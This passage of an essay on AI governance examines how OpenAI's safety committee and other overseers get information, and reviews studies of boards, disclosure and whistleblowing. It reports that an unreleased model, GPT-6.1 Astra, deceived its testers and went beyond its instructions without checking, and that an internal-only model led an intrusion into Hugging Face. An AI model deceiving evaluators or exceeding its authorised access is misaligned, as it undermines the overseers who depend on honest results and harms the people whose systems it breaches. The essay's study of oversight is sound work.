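The members also have different legal rights to information. Just before Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC was therefore a company director, entitled under Delaware law to inspect the company's records. This overlap makes their independence doubtful, but it gives them a right of access that Kolter lacks. He relies on his rights as chair. If Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board, he has neither a company director's rights nor the chair's. He would then depend more than any other member on the committee's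 general power to request evidence, though he may understand that evidence best.

Some warnings will reach the committee only if an employee decides to raise them. In October, Korbak and two colleagues told the SSC that their dismissal had made former coworkers afraid to speak openly. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which studied the agents' behaviour independently. They were defending their own conduct, so their account is only one side of a dispute. But if they are right that staff are afraid, the committee could lose a source of information that doesn't depend on management just as it gains a member who would know how to use it.

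OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission, and could use it to answer these criticisms. When Not For Private Gain wrote in September, OpenAI had not yet published its first report, which was due by about the end of October. The campaign wanted the report to include when the SSC had delayed models and why. Those details would also let readers tell whether the data behind Kolter's delays had changed anything besides the release date.

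### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking first. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

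By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described as an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The evidence against the model came from internal testing, in which it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The test results therefore reached someone who was able and willing to act on them.

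Neither account identifies that person or body. Management could have withdrawn the model on its own, followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice or given way to the SSC. Jain explained the decision, which suggests that management at least accepted it, but a company would probably present a decision by its board committee in much the same way.

If management acted on the advisory group's recommendation, the case would support the view that a well-informed body can influence decisions without a veto. The support would be weaker than it first appears, because the decision came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Releasing a model that deceived its testers and exceeded its instructions would have put the company's reputation at risk as well as the public, and management might not have followed the same advice a year earlier.

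The SSC's veto could also have influenced the outcome even if the committee never used it, because managers who expect the committee to reject a model have good reason to withdraw it first and avoid a formal refusal. Kolter's testimony makes this more believable, since it shows that the committee had already asked for delays and management had agreed. Outsiders can't tell whether management withdrew a model because it feared a veto or because the test results were bad.

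Fairly ordinary records could distinguish these explanations, such as the date the SSC received the test results, the advisory group's recommendation and any draft decision by management. If management had decided before the committee saw anything, the approval right could have influenced the decision only because management anticipated the committee's response. If management still wanted to release the model after reading the results and the committee stopped it, the committee's formal authority changed the outcome.

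OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but not what would happen to the model inside the company. According to Ray, Jain said that OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely even if they stayed inside the company. If OpenAI kept Astra, it would be an internal-only model, like the one that led the intrusion into Hugging Face. If employees went on using it, the SSC would need to know about that use as well as about the cancelled launch.

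## Experiments and statistics on informed overseers

In a laboratory, researchers decide who holds authority and who can hide facts, so they can separate causes that outsiders can't in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra's. Statistics on ordinary companies are useful because they include the many boards that never had a disaster. But none of the main studies covers a company that builds advanced AI, and most measure directors' information indirectly.

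### Authority and the effort to find things out

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play for money in a game much like Aghion and Tirole's model. The player who starts with authority can hand it to the other before both decide how hard to investigate. If neither learns which projects are good, both earn very little.

Many players kept authority even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Players with authority also put more effort into becoming informed than was in their financial interest. A large share of the players without authority put in too little, although they would have gained from being informed.

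This result supports the view that formal powers make overseers better informed, because people seem to look harder when the decision is theirs. The economic models leave out this reason. A committee that can halt a release may therefore read the same test reports more closely than a group that can only advise. The result also adds to the worry that managers will investigate less when an overseer can overrule them.

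Fehr and colleagues considered regret as an explanation for these choices. A player without authority may do the work, make a recommendation and see the other player disregard it. If people hold back effort to avoid that regret, an advisory group whose advice management often rejects could gradually investigate less thoroughly, even with full access to information.

By contrast, Angst and Borowiecki (2013), in *Delegation and motivation*, tested 130 people in a different game and found no support for the idea that participants work harder when someone else delegates a decision to them. Participants tended to see the decision as a burden. So authority may not motivate everyone, and part-time directors might be glad to leave a difficult release decision to management. Neither game involved anything like a technical report that takes days to understand, or a mistake that could hurt people who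 weren't taking part.

### People who trust a silent sender

In theory, an overseer with a veto can get information without any right to it, by treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason this way. In their game, a sender chooses whether to disclose information that a receiver wants.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to react. These expectations were accurate on average, so senders were mostly right to think that receivers would be too trusting about withheld information.

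A fairly small misjudgement of risk can remove the benefit of seeing test results. In the earlier release example, one model in ten is dangerous, and the overseer should refuse any model with more than a 25% chance of being dangerous. Suppose management tests 80 of its 100 models and shows only the good results. The overseer then sees no results for 28 models, because 20 are untested and 8 failed. Ten of these 28, or about 36%, are dangerous. An overseer who works this out refuses all 28 and gets 72 per model. One who puts the risk at 20% approves them all and gets 60, the same as if management had shown no results.

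If management tests every model, the overseer's estimate can be much further off and still lead to the right decision. Every model that management stays silent about is then dangerous, so any estimate above 25% is good enough. Requiring tests thus makes management's silence easier to interpret, even if the overseer has no right to the results.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A safety council gets very little feedback, because major releases may be more than three months apart and the council may never learn what a missing result would have shown. Directors have some advantages over players in a simple game, since they can ask follow-up questions and remember who misled them. But they know the executives personally, which may make it harder to assume the worst.

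A company that relies on voluntary disclosure therefore needs its overseers to be suspicious when information is missing. A VoxEU column about the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence." For a safety council, a written rule against approving a model with a missing test result could serve the same purpose, and it would let directors refuse without seeming to accuse anyone of hiding something.

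### Outside directors and the cost of information

Comparing boards in the real world is harder, because a company's performance and its board affect each other. A company in trouble may appoint more independent directors, for example, which can make independence look harmful. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by using the rules that followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals. These rules forced some companies to appoint more outside directors regardless of their performance, while others already complied.

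An early draft of Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2007) used data on 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. About 36% of the sample did not meet the new standards in 2000. The researchers treated a company as hard for outsiders to learn about if few stock analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed widely.

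On average, adding outside directors made no difference to performance, but this average combined two opposite effects. The table shows the draft's estimates of the effect of raising the share of outside directors by one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between companies.

| | Information is cheap | Information is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Up 1.6 percentage points | Down 2.2 percentage points |
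| Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets | Up 11% | Down 17.8% |

The published article reports the same pattern. It is some of the best statistical evidence that independence is not enough, since independent directors seem to have done harm where they found it hard to learn about the company. Easy access to information wasn't enough either, because companies that were easy to learn about did better once they had more outside directors. Information and independence each seem to help more when the other is present. The study doesn't show whether information matters more than formal authority, because the boards it compared had much the same legal powers.

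Duchin and colleagues also found that companies had fewer outside directors where outsiders had more difficulty getting information, perhaps because the companies understood the problem. A frontier AI company is probably in this position, since outsiders find it hard to judge what a new model can do. If so, adding independent members to its safety council without giving them better access to information could make the council worse.

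These data are only weak evidence about AI oversight, however. Analysts' forecasts measure how well the stock market understands a company's earnings, and a company with very predictable profits could still hide its safety tests from its directors. The study also measured boards' performance by profit and market value. A safety council that delays a dangerous model might lower both and still be doing its job.

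The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, point out that the companies forced to change had chosen their earlier boards, probably because of their own characteristics. They may have differed from the other companies in ways that also affected later performance. Managers can respond to a more independent board by releasing more information, so how hard information is to get may change along with the board.

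### What directors ask for and what they oppose

Studies of who sits on a board can't show what happens in its meetings. In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) classified 2,459 issues from 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. They used minutes that covered a year at each company and recorded what everyone said.

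Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and opposed the chief executive, at least in part, in only 2.5% of decisions. Kolter described a similar pattern at OpenAI's SSC. If votes against management are this rare, most of a board's influence must come from other sources, which could include the threat of a vote.

The votes also understate disagreement, because directors usually settle their differences with the chief executive before voting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), a working paper that preceded the article, describes two boards that wanted large cuts to a proposed budget. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive said that interfering with it was close to a vote of no confidence. Both boards had the figures and the power to refuse, so it seems that the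 first was more willing to confront its chief executive.

Two other boards in the working paper had to approve expensive early retirement plans. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown of the costs, but the directors still asked who would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting the answers. Their questions delayed the plan but apparently didn't change it. The directors could delay it only because it needed their approval.

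Without that requirement, a board may be well informed but have little say, because management can report decisions after making them. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about the search for a replacement, then chose the new partner and reported the choice as an update. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

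Management also controlled which options the directors saw, and in 99% of cases they saw only one proposal. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, it refused for several months and told the people who disagreed to settle the matter among themselves. The board may have found the decision burdensome, as Angst and Borowiecki's participants did. A right to see rejected options would help only directors who are willing to choose between them.

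At another company, the board received regular figures on operations. As the figures got worse, the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree that they wanted a new chief executive. They had seen the earlier figures, so they were better placed than a receiver who sees nothing. Even so, a rule requiring the figures at every meeting, with an explanation for any gap, might have made them act sooner.

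The data cover only eleven companies in one country, nine of them wholly owned by the state. Most of the directors earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, so they had less to gain from the company's success than directors elsewhere. One of the researchers classified all the issues, which keeps the standards consistent but makes it harder to rule out her own errors of judgement. The minutes don't cover private conversations or show how often directors received what they asked for. The share of issues on which directors requested information ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another.

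### Staff reports and later lawsuits

Researchers can use staff hotlines to test whether an incident feed is useful. Many hotlines cover more than the accounting concerns that Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to cover. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems.

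The researchers found that companies with more reports later had fewer fines and important lawsuits, and paid less for them. If more reports simply meant more problems, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the same researchers' post about an earlier version of the study covering more than 900 companies, gives the size of the difference by comparing companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their hotlines.

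| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The researchers think reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. That is plausible, but the study can't prove it, because nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random. Companies whose staff trust management enough to report problems may also be less likely to cheat customers or mistreat workers. Companies that used their hotlines actively were also more profitable and, in a smaller sample, had better corporate governance. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotlines and so benefits from a favourable result.

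Even if reports do prevent lawsuits, the study shows only that information helps managers, not that passing reports to an overseer gives the overseer power over them. More than half of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment, many of which managers may be happy to fix. An overseer is most useful when someone accuses the managers themselves in a report, or when the remedy would delay something the managers want. Those reports may be a small part of the total, and we can learn little about them from the study's averages.

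The findings do suggest that an overseer should treat a low number of reports as a possible warning. According to NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, compliance officers at many companies said their executives had a "goal" of zero reports. An executive can get close to that by not telling staff about the hotline. If the quarterly updates required by California's AI law show no staff reports, a director should first find out whether employees know about the channel and feel safe using it. If Korbak and his colleagues are right about fear among OpenAI's staff, a fall in reports there would be a bad sign.

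### When there is too much to read

Two million reports from a thousand companies come to about 2,000 per company. A committee of part-time directors could not read that many carefully, and an AI company's test logs would be far longer. This is a serious objection to broad information rights. Management could hide a bad result by sending the committee everything, and later say truthfully that the committee had received it.

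Judging by the Israeli minutes, a board has little time for each subject. The minutes recorded every participant's statements but filled only 4,758 pages, or just under two pages per issue. At that rate, the discussion of an important test result would take up only a page or two of minutes.

The closest statistical evidence on overload is less discouraging for overseers. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored management better. Their chief executives received less excess pay and were more likely to lose their jobs over poor performance, and the companies manipulated their earnings less. But the boards seem to have given worse advice, since their companies made poorer acquisitions and were worth less, especially if the business was complex or the board was small.

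So a heavier workload seems to hurt directors as advisers more than as monitors. A safety council has to do both jobs, because it checks whether staff followed the rules and judges dangers that no rule anticipated. AI companies are complex and their safety committees are small, and the study found the greatest loss of value under those conditions. But committee work isn't the same as reading, and directors on more committees may also learn more about the company. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that time spent on independent committees leaves directors with fewer chances to question managers, a problem that giving them less to read wouldn't fix.

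An overseer can hire staff, have someone select the important material, or look at the raw records when something seems wrong. Each of these deals with a different part of the problem, though people sometimes treat them as alternatives.

Staff can read more reports than directors can, and they can follow up on them. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), Welch and Stubben advise directors who see more reports to ask whether the compliance team has enough resources to investigate them. They found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that the people who file such reports often want to talk to someone before revealing everything. A director who gets the report in a quarterly bundle probably won't call that person, but an analyst working for the committee could.

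Out of every 1,000 hotline reports, only about 7 concern accounting and 81 concern workplace safety, so sorting by subject alone can leave a manageable number to read. But a filter that seems sensible can remove the wrong reports. Welch and Stubben found that secondhand reports, which investigators often discount, were more likely than firsthand ones to help prevent lawsuits and fines. A firsthand report may be about a broken thermostat, while a secondhand one may be about a colleague suspected of embezzlement.

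If managers design the filter, they can leave out whatever embarrasses them, as the chief executive with the worsening figures did. The overseer could instead agree on the categories beforehand and require certain items, such as any failed safety test, to be passed on in full. The overseer's staff could then adjust the categories as they learned what the filter was missing.

Raw access lets the overseer check management's selection of reports without reading them all. Suppose management forwards 20 reports out of 1,000 and holds back 50 serious ones among the other 980. If the overseer's staff pick 60 of the 980 at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the serious reports. Finding one would be enough to show that something was wrong with the selection, and management would know that it might be caught.

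A random check is much less effective if management is hiding only a few reports. With 5 serious reports among the 980, the same sample has about a 27% chance of finding any. To find a single alarming memo, the overseer would need a tip from someone who had seen it, or a rule that sends that kind of memo straight to the committee.
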